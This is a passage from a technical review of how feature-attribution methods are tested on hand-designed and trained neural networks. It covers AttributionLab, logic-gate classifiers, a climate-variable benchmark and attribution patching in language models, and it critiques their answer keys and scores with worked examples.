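Integrated gradients was nearly perfect on one network and no better than chance on another that gives the same classifications. A benchmark with only one of these networks would have supported either recommending the method or rejecting it, depending on which network it used.

### Turning up the saturation

The counting version of the pair detector has a setting, u, that controls how saturated its units are. Each symbol enters the memory through tanh(u · x), where x is 1 if the symbol is present and 0 otherwise. Hao ran the gradient-based methods on the string *accb* with u between 0.6 and 64.

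Gradient × input depends on the slope of this function at x = 1, which is u/cosh²(u). The slope is 0.44 at u = 0.7 and 0.005 at u = 4. At u = 8 it is about 0.000004, and gradient × input assigned zero to every symbol, although the network still detected the pair. Integrated gradients still gave non-zero attributions at u = 64 because it averages the slope from x = 0 to x = 1. That average is tanh(u), which approaches 1 as u grows.

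The attributions from integrated gradients looked different at u = 8, 16 and 64, although v differs by less than 0.001 among these three networks. Hao took this as a practical failure of implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues claim for integrated gradients because the method uses only the function's slopes. Hao acknowledged that the three functions are not strictly equal, so the formal property still holds.

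The three networks are nearly identical only on actual strings, where x is 0 or 1. At x = 0.02, tanh(8x) is 0.16 and tanh(64x) is 0.86. Integrated gradients uses the gradients at such points between the reference and the input, so it is applied to three quite different functions. The interacting-features model had the same problem with its switch, which was only ever 0 or 1. To predict integrated gradients on a network with yes-or-no inputs, a designer also has to specify how the network behaves between those two values, even though no real input falls there.

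## Realistic-looking designed networks on which methods still disagree

A network that meets the agreement conditions over its whole input range computes a weighted sum, which is not a realistic way to classify photographs. Two research groups have set the weights by hand for more realistic image classifiers, with convolutional layers and several classes. The definitions of attribution disagree on these classifiers, so the designers argued from how each network works that one attribution is correct, and used it as the ground truth.

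### A network that counts coloured pixels

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) first explain why they set the weights by hand as well as designing the data. They trained a network on two images, one per class. Each image had an object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and either object was enough to tell the classes apart. The network classified both images correctly, but when they showed it the objects separately, it was always right about the edge objects and no better than chance on the central ones. An answer key that included the central objects would have penalised any method that described this network correctly.

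Their main hand-set network identifies the most common non-background colour in a picture. Each picture has four patches (triangles, squares or circles) of random size, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). About half the pixels in each patch, picked at random, have the background colour.

The first layers detect the colours. They start from a unit that checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

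I₍>i₎(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

This is 0 up to i, rises to 1 at i + 1 and stays there. The difference between two neighbouring checks picks out a single number N:

I_N(x) = ReLU(I₍>N−1₎(x) − I₍>N₎(x))

For whole numbers the result is 1 at N and 0 everywhere else. Between whole numbers it is a narrow peak, equal to 0.5 at N + 0.5, for example. A colour with values (R, G, B) needs three of these detectors and one more unit:

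C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

If all three values match, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. If any value is off by one step or more, the total is at most 0 and the detector does not activate.

The next layers count. In the simpler version, each convolutional kernel (a small grid of weights that moves across the image) has weights of 1 and moves by its own width, so it adds up blocks of pixels without overlap. A 3 × 3 kernel followed by a 2 × 2 kernel sums a 6 × 6 image. Trained networks don't have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also made a version in which several kernels read the same block and a second layer combines their outputs. Let w_ij be the weight of kernel i for pixel j, and m_i the second layer's weight for kernel i. The block still counts correctly if

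Σᵢ w_ij · m_i = 1, for every pixel j

For example, a network with two input pixels could have kernels with weights (0.3, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), and second-layer weights of 1. If only the first pixel is on, the kernels give 0.3 and 0.7, which sum to 1. If both are on, they give 1.2 and 0.8, which sum to 2. The designer can pick most of the weights at random and solve for the rest. Because a ReLU follows each kernel, the kernel totals must also never be negative, a requirement the formula leaves out. With kernels (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the weights for each pixel again sum to 1, but if only the first pixel is on, the second kernel's total is negative, so its ReLU outputs 0 and the count is 1.5 instead of 1.

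A few layers after the counting layers leave the counts unchanged and are there to give the network the usual shape of an image classifier. A softmax then turns the counts into probabilities.

### Simulating unfamiliar inputs

To imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added redundant channels that respond to any colour other than the four target colours and the background:

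R(r, g, b) = ReLU(1 − Σ Cᵢ(r, g, b))

The sum includes a detector for the background colour. R is 0 for a familiar colour and 1 for an unfamiliar one. The paper gives the value as 1 in both cases, which contradicts its formula. These channels feed into the counting layers through random weights, so a pixel of an unfamiliar colour changes the counts unpredictably. Black counts as unfamiliar, although it looks almost the same as the background.

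### Every coloured pixel matters, and matters equally

The answer key gives +1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. Zhang and colleagues justify these values on the grounds that adding a coloured pixel to the background always affects the output, and that every coloured pixel affects it equally.

Both properties hold for the counts. An extra orange pixel raises the orange count by 1 wherever it is and whatever surrounds it. If each pixel is one feature and the reference is (20, 20, 20), the orange count is additive, and ablation and the Shapley value both give each orange pixel 1. They give pixels of other colours 0, because those pixels don't affect the orange count. So the −1 in the key can only come from the softmax, where a higher count for one colour lowers the probability of the others.

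On the probabilities, the pixels no longer matter equally. Suppose the four colours have 10, 8, 5 and 5 pixels. The winning colour has a probability of 0.870, and removing one pixel changes it as follows:

| Pixel removed | New probability | Ablation | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning colour (10 pixels) | 0.712 | 0.158 | 1 |
| Second colour (8 pixels) | 0.941 | −0.070 | −1 |
| Third or fourth colour (5 pixels) | 0.874 | −0.003 | −1 |
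| Background | 0.870 | 0 | 0 |

A pixel of the second colour matters more than twenty times as much as a pixel of the third. With larger patches, the differences become extreme. If the winning colour leads by 20 pixels, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in single precision, so removing a pixel of any colour doesn't change the computed value.

The key is exactly right for the winning count minus the other three counts. That function is additive over pixels, and ablation and the Shapley value both give +1, −1 and 0 for it. However, the counts and the probabilities are different functions.

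The scoring only partly corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues rescale each attribution map so that its largest positive value is 1 and its most negative value is −1. They then compute precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the amount of attribution on the relevant pixels divided by the amount in the key. In the example, exact ablation of the probability has a precision of 1, but its recall for the negative pixels is only 0.47 because the ten pixels of the two rarest colours have almost no effect.

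### Three channels in one pixel

The methods disagree more when the features are the three colour values of each pixel, as they are in most attribution programs. For example, with the true background as the reference, the output of the detector for orange, (255, 127, 0), rises from 0 to 1 on an orange pixel.

| Definition | Red | Green | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 235 | 107 | −20 | 322 |
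| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.649 | 0.296 | 0.055 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 |

Ablation and the Shapley value differ because the detector consists of a single three-way interaction. Resetting any one channel to 20 drops the detector's output from 1 to 0, so ablation gives each channel the full 1, while the Shapley value gives each channel 1/3.

Gradient × input fails for another reason. An orange pixel sits exactly on top of all three peaks, where the slope is undefined. If the gradient of a ReLU at its kink is set to 0, as is usual, the slope comes out as 1 in each channel. Gradient × input multiplies these slopes by the pixel's differences from the background, which are 235, 107 and −20, so the total of 322 depends on how far the colour is from the background. A pure blue pixel, (0, 0, 255), gets a total of 195 by the same calculation, although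 it adds exactly as much to its own count as the orange one.

Integrated gradients gives the right total in exact arithmetic. As the pixel moves from grey to orange, the detector outputs zero until the last 1/362 of the path, where 362 is the sum of the three distances. All the credit comes from that 0.28% of the path and is split among the channels in proportion to their distances. A program can easily miss such a short stretch. A sum over 50 equal steps, using the slope at the middle of each step, returns zero for all three channels. With 200 steps, one midpoint falls within the stretch and the total is 1.81.

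### How the methods scored

Zhang and colleagues ran integrated gradients and occlusion with two references, the usual black and the true background. Both methods had much higher precision with the true background. With black, integrated gradients gave random positive and negative credit to the background pixels.

Such a small change in colour matters because of the redundant channels. Without them, black and the background colour both leave all four colour detectors at 0, so ablating whole pixels gives the same result with either reference. With them, turning a background pixel black switches on the redundant channels and changes the counts. Background pixels therefore do affect this network when black is the reference, and a method that gives them credit is correct for that reference, but the key uses the background colour. This true reference also guarantees that background pixels get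 zero credit under integrated gradients, so some of the gain in precision is automatic.

Even with the true reference, integrated gradients still evaluates the network on unfamiliar inputs. A pixel moving from grey to orange passes through hundreds of colours that are neither target nor background, and the redundant channels are on for almost the entire path. The effects of switching these channels on and off again cancel only if the later layers respond equally at both ends, which the softmax does not guarantee.

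Occlusion still scored well below perfect with the true reference. Zhang and colleagues removed 5 × 5 pixel windows and name the window size as one cause. In their images, about half of every window inside a patch is background, and those pixels get part of the window's credit, so precision can't be much above one half.

LIME has a similar problem. It divides an image into segments called superpixels and gives every pixel in a segment the same credit. Its scores differed noticeably between two standard segmentation algorithms and rose substantially with the Segment Anything Model, a large trained network that outlines objects.

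DeepSHAP, the version of SHAP that builds on DeepLIFT, reliably identified the coloured pixels but often got their signs wrong. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour could receive opposite signs. The colour detector alone shouldn't cause this, because with the true background as the reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives each channel of an orange pixel +1/3, the same as the Shapley value. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSHAP only with the black reference and measured the output after the softmax, so the redundant channels or the softmax may be responsible. Repeating the run with the true background would help separate these causes, as it did for integrated gradients.

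Several methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, found the winning colour but none of the pixels that count against it. Zhang and colleagues explain that such methods usually start from the score before the softmax, which the other colours don't affect. That can't explain the result for guided backpropagation, which started after the softmax according to their settings, but it discards negative signals anyway, as it did on the offset design. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions by weighting a convolutional layer's outputs by their gradients, also lost precision because enlarging its coarse map to the size of the image blurs the map.

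### Counting white pixels with a remainder

Zhang and colleagues built a second network with 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the white pixels in a black-and-white picture and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. The key assigns 1 to each white pixel and 0 to each black one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients all had near-perfect precision and recall on almost every picture. The usual zero reference is the true background in these pictures.

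These scores don't show how much the methods disagree about the amounts. With 100 white pixels, removing one lowers the output from 10 to 9, so ablation gives each pixel 1 and the attributions sum to 100. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the actual change of 10 equally, giving each pixel 0.1. After rescaling, every attribution in both lists is 1.

If a picture has 90 white pixels, the output is 0. Removing one raises the output to 29, so ablation gives each pixel −29. Ablation also gets a perfect score here, because the test ignores signs. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value correctly give every pixel zero, since the output is the same as for a black picture, but their recall is zero. Pictures like this may be among the few exceptions that Zhang and colleagues found.

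### Testing the tests

Researchers who have no ground truth often score an attribution by changing pixels and measuring how the output changes. *Deletion* blacks out pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest, and the score is better the faster the predicted class's probability falls. *Insertion* starts from a black canvas and restores the pixels in the same order. The correlation form of Sensitivity-n blacks out random groups of pixels. All three scores can reflect the network's reaction to an unfamiliar picture rather than the importance of the pixels.

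Zhang and colleagues measured this on the colour network by ranking eight attribution methods twice, once by a score against the answer key and once by each metric. These are the rank correlations they published, alongside the values that their published ranks actually give:

| Metric | Published, with unfamiliar-input behaviour | Published, without | From the ranks, with | From the ranks, without |
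|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.36 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

Both sets of numbers seem to support the conclusion that the metrics become less reliable when the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, but the ranking criterion also differs between the two conditions. The methods were ranked by how well they found the winning colour when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, and by how well they found all the coloured pixels when it did not.

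Much of the apparent effect comes from that switch. Deletion ranks the eight methods in the same order under both conditions, so its entire improvement comes from the change of key. If the all-colours ranking is used as the key throughout, Insertion improves from 0.50 to 0.76, Deletion stays at 0.67 and Sensitivity-n goes from 0.40 to 0.43. If the winning-colour ranking is used throughout, none of the three improves. An appendix describes the second network as simplified but still containing redundant channels, and reports no significant improvement. With only eight methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

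The mechanism is still sound, since the weights show that black pixels disturb the counts. It should affect Insertion most, because Insertion starts from an entirely black picture. But the published ranks give little information about the size of the effect.

On the white-pixel network, the three metrics correlated with the key at 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. Because of the remainder, Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the metrics to change one pixel at a time and record whether the output changed. This amounts to counting white pixels, so high correlations were almost guaranteed. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) also uses synthetic ground truth to examine the metrics themselves.

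### A classifier made of logic gates

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a hand-set convolutional classifier that works like a logic circuit. Each picture is a 3 × 3 grid of small patterns called concepts. Four convolutional layers detect parts of the patterns and combine them into concepts, and three more layers combine the concepts into classes. One class requires a given concept in both of two positions, another requires it in exactly one of them, and another requires it to be absent from the first four positions.

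Every gate is a single unit whose output is clipped between 0 and 1:

| Gate | Input weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1, 1 | 0 |
| NOT | −1 | 1 |

The answer key is computed backwards from the class score. AND and NOT gates pass their full influence to every input. An OR gate divides its influence among the inputs that are on.

Neither rule follows from the circuit itself. With both inputs on and a reference of zero, the four definitions treat the two gates like this, per input:

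| Gate | Brandt and colleagues | Gradient × input | Ablation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Where a unit's total exactly equals the clipping limit, the table uses the slope just below it.) The key agrees with ablation at AND gates and with the Shapley value at OR gates. Both choices are defensible. Removing either input turns an AND gate off, so each input is fully responsible. The two inputs to an OR gate are interchangeable, and giving both zero credit would leave the output unexplained. In the XAI-Units benchmark, Lee and colleagues instead split the credit equally between the inputs at both kinds of gate when both inputs are on.

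Rescaling removes the difference if a circuit has only AND gates, but not if it mixes the two. One of the concepts has the form (A or B) and C and D. When all four parts are present, the attributions, divided by the largest value in each list, are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues' key | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
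| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

None of the definitions matches the key. Integrated gradients matches the key on a lone OR gate, but in this network the OR gate saturates by the halfway point of the path, before the AND gates open.

For single pixels, the key multiplies each detector weight by the pixel's value, which is gradient × input with a zero (black) reference. For a concept that lowers the class score, it multiplies the weight by 1 minus the pixel's value, which makes the reference white. The same list therefore uses both references.

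Brandt and colleagues scored 14 methods with weighted forms of precision and recall, separately for pixels that raise and lower the score. The overall score is the average of the four numbers. These are nine of the methods:

| Method | Precision, positive | Recall, positive | Precision, negative | Recall, negative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
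| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 0.14 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Deconvnet | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

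The two top-scoring methods have an advantage because the key uses their own formula at the pixel level. Grad-CAM's perfect precision on negative pixels is an artefact, because it never returns a negative value and the metric counts precision as perfect when there are no negative values to check. If that precision were set to zero, Grad-CAM's overall score would be 0.21. The low scores of KernelSHAP and LIME are hard to interpret, because both returned one value per pixel for a network whose detectors each read a single colour channel.

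One failure doesn't depend on how the key divides credit. Grad-CAM highlighted a concept wherever it appeared in the picture, even in positions that the classifier ignores. Ablating a concept in an ignored position changes nothing, and the other three definitions also give it zero. Grad-CAM highlights these positions because it combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which detects concepts everywhere, and the network selects positions only in later layers.

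### Credit for something that isn't there

Brandt and colleagues also report that no method fully explained the class defined by a missing concept. They argue that the explanation should show the places where the concept could have been, but most methods left those places blank.

With a zero reference, an absent concept should get no attribution under any of the four definitions, as was the case for the heart rate of zero in XAI-Units. It can get credit only if the reference is a picture in which the concept is present. For example, if a gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are off and the reference is (1, 1), ablation gives each absent input 1 and the Shapley value gives each 0.5.

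The class that requires a concept in exactly one of two positions raises the same issue. Brandt and colleagues want attribution methods to credit both the present concept and the absent one. Only Deconvnet, KernelSHAP and LIME gave the absent concept any credit, and Deconvnet did so for the wrong reason. The circuit computes "A or B, and not both". Deconvnet credits the absent B for its part in "A or B", where its weight is positive. B's actual role is in "not both", where Deconvnet discards the negative gradient.

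The key could not cover absence combined with OR gates. If a concept can take several forms and none is present, it isn't clear which pixels should get the credit, so Brandt and colleagues left such pictures out of the test.

### BEAM

Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) presented a successor, *BEAM*, at a pattern recognition conference in Lyon in August 2026. It includes a convolutional classifier and a hand-set *vision transformer*, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. They again find that methods perform unequally on positive and negative pixels, highlight irrelevant copies of a concept and fail to explain absences. They also find that methods incorrectly explain non-linear relationships between input and output.

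*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, so it makes sense to test a transformer separately.

*BEAM* contrasts its ground truth with the "guessed" ones of earlier benchmarks. The designers know exactly what their networks compute, but they still have to decide how to divide the credit at a gate, and they face more of these decisions with transformers. Attention multiplies the information from each patch by a weight that itself depends on the image. Such products are interactions, so a designer who wants an additive transformer has to fix the attention weights in advance, which removes what distinguishes it from a convolutional network.

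## What a pass or a fail proves, and whether it carries over to trained networks

A tester whose program returns the right list for a hand-set network would like to conclude that it works on other networks too. Zhang and colleagues, who built AttributionLab, wrote a definition that makes clear how far one test is from supporting that. An attribution method A is faithful on a class of models F, at a threshold γ, if

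M(A(f, D), f, D) ≥ γ, for every model f in F

where D is the data and M is a score for how well the attributions match the features that the model uses. A single model with a score below γ refutes the claim. Passing on one model, or on a hundred, doesn't establish it, because the class contains other models. Zhang and colleagues say this explicitly and call their test a sanity check.

Whether a method passes depends on the score and the threshold. The test used the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, and a threshold of 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when the signs of its attributions were ignored and failed when positive or negative attributions were scored separately. LIME failed at 0.5 with one standard segmentation algorithm, and with another it passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6. An agreement network needs no such threshold, because the right answer is a list of exact numbers and a tester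 can require the attributions to equal them up to rounding.

A failure also refutes a method only for classes that contain the network it failed on. A failure on AttributionLab's colour counter is a counterexample if F contains every convolutional ReLU network, but not if F contains only networks trained on photographs. Zhang and colleagues consider this the main remaining difficulty, which is why they gave their networks a conventional architecture and size. But if the class is very broad, a refutation doesn't show how often the method fails in practice. Gradient × input, for example, is unfaithful on the class of all ReLU networks because it fails on any network with a saturated output.

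### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a correct program always passes a test and a faulty one passes with probability p. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 1/p. If one program in ten is faulty, the odds start at 9 to 1. With p = 1/4, a pass raises them to 36 to 1 and lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 2.7%.

The value of p depends on which faults are likely and whether the network exposes them. Take a program that should compute gradient × input with a zero reference, and run it on the two designs for 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ at (1, −1, 0.5). These are four possible faults:

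| Fault | Paired design | Offset design |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads relevance as LRP does, with the biases left out | Passes | Fails |
| Drops negative signals, like guided backpropagation | Passes | Fails |
| Measures from non-zero feature means | Fails | Fails |
| Uses DeepLIFT's ratios in place of slopes | Passes | Passes |
| p, if the four are equally likely | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Factor by which a pass raises the odds | 1.33 | 4 |

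When a program passes on both designs, the correct factor is still 4, not the 5.33 that comes from multiplying the two factors, because the only fault that survives the offset design also survives the paired design. Testing a thousand more inputs from the permitted range wouldn't help, since DeepLIFT is always right on these two designs. The network ReLU(x₁) + A − B does expose this fault, because DeepLIFT gives credit to its decoy. After that, only faults that nobody thought of remain, and p can't be calculated for them.

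One group of such faults is easy to predict, because these networks contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, while a language model also has attention, normalisation layers and smoother activation functions. A program that mishandles only attention still passes every test on a ReLU network, so p is 1 for that fault.

The calculation assumes that a correct program never fails. That may not hold for methods that use random samples, but it does hold for Shapley sampling on an additive function, where even one random order gives the exact answer. A failure on an agreement network is therefore close to proof that the program isn't computing any of the four definitions from the stated reference.

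A correct program for gradient × input and a correct program for the Shapley value both pass with probability 1. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so a pass does not change the odds between the two programs.

### The case against easy networks

That last result also leads to the most obvious complaint about agreement networks. Most users want to know which method to choose, and here every sound method gets full marks, as on the weighted sum in XAI-Units. But the test does protect users from choosing between methods when one of the programs is broken. It also takes little effort, since the network is tiny and anyone can check the answer on paper. A hand-set classifier exposed a misplaced normalising step in Captum's DeepLIFT that trained networks had not revealed.

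A deeper worry is that the agreement conditions hold where the choice of method matters least. A researcher who picks the wrong method for a network full of interactions won't discover the mistake by testing it on a network without any. The designer can fix this by increasing the interaction k in the offset design, which separates ablation from the Shapley value by k/2 per feature. If a program's results scatter by up to t in either direction, the two definitions can't be confused once k/2 exceeds 2t. With a scatter of 0.01, k only has to exceed 0.04. The agreement network, at k = 0, is still needed as the control.

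A method that assumes linearity will also look perfect if it is tested only on agreement networks. One such explainer could fit a single linear regression to a network's outputs over the whole data set and report each coefficient times the feature's value. It would be exactly right on a network that computes a weighted sum, but badly wrong on the backup network, which computes max(x₁, x₂). With inputs spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, both regression coefficients are 0.5. At (1, 0), only x₁ differs from its reference, and all four definitions give it the whole output of 1, but the regression gives it 0.5.

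The benchmark designers are cautious about what their results prove. Lee and colleagues write that performance on hand-set networks may not represent real-world performance, and they don't claim to offer a definitive ranking. But they argue that setting a model by hand is the only way to guarantee that it behaves as expected. Zhang and colleagues warn that an evaluation based only on designed networks might be biased. They also concede that their networks don't fully resemble trained ones and don't include transformers.

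Zhang and colleagues are less cautious about failures, arguing that a method that is unfaithful in the laboratory is unreliable elsewhere. Their evidence is a set of attribution maps for VGG16, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs, in which DeepSHAP again gave neighbouring pixels opposite signs. But as they note, nobody can be sure which pixels VGG16 uses, so the maps show that the behaviour recurs but not that it is wrong. The size of a failure may not carry over either. Gradient × input did far worse on XAI-Units' hand-set OR model than on networks trained for the same task.

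### The blame problem

Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised the difficulty of telling a method's faults from the network's. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) named this difficulty and looked for it in every common type of test.

In one example, an image network labels a photograph as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird. Suppose LIME correctly gives most of the credit to the bird's body, but when a tester removes those pixels, the network still labels the image "bird". A deletion test would count this against LIME. But the network was never trained on birds with missing bodies, so its label for the altered picture may be wrong despite high confidence.

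The same ambiguity affects tests that add a little noise to an input and penalise the method if its attributions change a lot, because the network's own output may change abruptly near a decision boundary. In tests on synthetic data, the network may not have learned the rule that generated the data. Some researchers scramble a network's weights and expect the attributions to change, but a scrambled network can keep some of its useful structure. Others ask people to predict a model's answers from its attributions, but poor predictions may only mean that the people didn't understand the task.

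Akhavan Rahnama exempts one type of test, in which the correct attribution comes from the weights of a simple model such as a linear regression. Nobody has to guess what the model learned, so any error must come from the explanation. Lee and colleagues give the same reason for setting weights by hand. But Akhavan Rahnama cautions that each kind of model needs its own definition of the correct attribution, and that a method that succeeds on simple models may still fail on the black-box models it was developed for.

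The exemption does not account for errors in the answer key. Akhavan Rahnama also led the benchmark in which LIME and KernelSHAP seemed to fail on logistic regression. The weights were known there, but the answer key was a likely cause of the apparent failures, as it was in some of the XAI-Units tests. Even when the model is known, a failure can come from either the program or the key. An agreement network rules out the key as well, provided that the tester states the reference value, because all four definitions produce the same key.

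### How close trained networks come

Ancona and colleagues found that all their methods were equivalent on a shallow network for film reviews, but this was unusual among the trained networks they tested. Inception V3, a deep network for classifying photographs, was the opposite extreme. All the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered its output, and their attribution maps were full of fine-grained noise.

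Occlusion gives a visual check of additivity. If pixels contributed independently, covering a patch would change the output by the sum of its pixels' contributions, so larger patches would produce a blurrier version of the same map. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of different sizes, the maps differed by more than blur, and only those made with the larger squares highlighted the main subject.

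Even a small network for handwritten digits did not meet the conditions. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave a lot of credit to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. Ancona and colleagues then removed pixels in the order given by each method. Removing the pixels ranked highest by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Their explanation amounts to an interaction between pixels, since a single stray pixel in the middle matters little when many others are still empty, but several together stop the digit from looking like a zero.

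Some pairs of methods still gave similar attributions. DeepLIFT stayed close to integrated gradients on most of the networks but diverged on an LSTM, whose gates multiply their inputs. On one digit network with tanh units, gradient × input was closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods were. This can happen if the network's output is nearly linear in each pixel but each pixel's effect depends on the others. Agreement between two methods, even on every input, is therefore weak evidence that a trained network is close to linear.

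For small networks trained on tables of numbers, part of the disagreement disappears when it is measured differently. Koenen and Wright found that the methods disagreed about the order of each COMPAS defendant's features. But when they took one feature at a time and correlated its attributions across defendants, most methods agreed well, except those that report plain slopes. This fits their view that reference values cause much of the disagreement. On a linear model, changing the reference shifts a feature's attributions by the same amount for everyone, so the old and new attributions have a correlation of 1 across people.

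### A network trained on a known sum

Climate scientists have tried to combine a known ground truth with a trained network. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, invented a climate variable that depends on sea surface temperatures at 458 points around the globe. The variable is a sum of piecewise-linear curves, one for each point, and each curve has five break points, including one at zero. With a zero reference, the correct attribution to a point is the value of its curve at the input temperature.

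They drew a million artificial temperature maps with the same correlations between places as in real observations, and trained a ReLU network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them. On the rest, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output. A linear regression explained 65%. They then correlated each method's attribution map with the true one:

| Model and method | Average correlation with the truth |
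|---|---|
| Network, gradient × input | about 0.8 |
| Network, integrated gradients | about 0.8 |
| Network, ablation | about 0.8 |
| Network, LRP with biases in the denominators | about 0.8 |
| Network, plain gradient or SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Linear regression, gradient × input | about 0.55 |

Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the methods in the first four rows capture the true function very closely. The plain gradient fails, as expected from the example of the two investments. But 0.8 is a low score for ablation and integrated gradients, because both would score exactly 1 on the true function, which is additive. The shortfall of 0.2 must come from the network or from the numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

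The correlated inputs can explain how a network that captures 99% of the variance gets the contributions so wrong. Suppose the truth is x₁ + x₂ and the network has learned 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so that both contributions are off by half. Its error is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is tiny when the two inputs are nearly equal. If both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the error has a variance of 0.025 and the true output a variance of 3.9, so the network explains 99.4% of the variance. With independent inputs it would explain only 75%, and the error would be easy to notice.

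Mamalakis and colleagues say the comparison is fair only if the network fits the function almost perfectly, so they generated a million maps. But a near-perfect fit to the output isn't enough when neighbouring temperatures are this strongly correlated. It would be a much better safeguard with independent inputs, which they mention as an option.

The score for gradient × input is odd for a different reason. The method seems to have done better on the imperfect network than it would have on the true function. It should be wrong wherever a break point lies between zero and the actual temperature, and a rough calculation, with break points and slopes drawn as in the paper, gives a correlation of only about 0.7 on the true function. Perhaps the network smoothed out some of the bends, which would bring its slope at the input closer to its average slope. Testing the method on a hand-set network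 with the same curves would show whether this is the explanation.

The benchmark revealed one fault that the imperfect fit can't explain. The α-β version of LRP, with α = 1, gave every point the same sign as the network's output, so whole oceans that lowered the output appeared to raise it. The rule's formula makes this unavoidable, and it happened throughout the test maps. A companion study, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), applies the same additive construction to convolutional networks.

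### Patching the components of language models

The most detailed recent comparisons concern the internal parts of language models instead of their inputs. To find out what an attention head or a neuron does, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy the component's activation from one run into the other, and record the change in output. This is *activation patching*, a form of ablation that uses the other prompt's activation as the reference value. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a single backward pass by multiplying the output's slope with respect to each activation by the difference in that activation between the two prompts, which makes it gradient × input with the same reference.

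These two definitions match on every multilinear function. A close match in a language model would therefore show that the output is nearly linear in each component, but it would not show whether the components' combined effect is the sum of their separate effects.

The match is often poor. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters on three tasks: choosing the right name to end a sentence, continuing a text with a larger number, and completing a fact. For the five components with the largest exact effects, they divided the average error of the gradient estimate by the range of the exact effects:

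| Task | GPT-2 (124M) | Pythia (410M) | Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma-2 (2B) | Llama-3.1 (8B) | Gemma-2 (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 18% | 22% | 15% | 17% | 20% | – |
| Larger number | 44% | 36% | – | 7% | 20% | – |
| Fact | – | 69% | 42% | 52% | 53% | 61% |

Larger models are not consistently closer to linear. The task makes more difference, but the researchers also changed the prompts differently across tasks. They swapped the two people in the names task, and replaced a word with a random one in the number and fact tasks.

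In some cases, the order of the components was more accurate than the amounts. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, ranged from 0.35 on Pythia to 0.72 on Gemma-2 (2B) with facts, where the amounts were off by 52%. But a few large errors can matter a lot to someone who keeps only the top-ranked components. In GPT-2's name task, one attention head ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by its gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small, so a researcher who kept the top 20 by gradient estimate would have discarded it.

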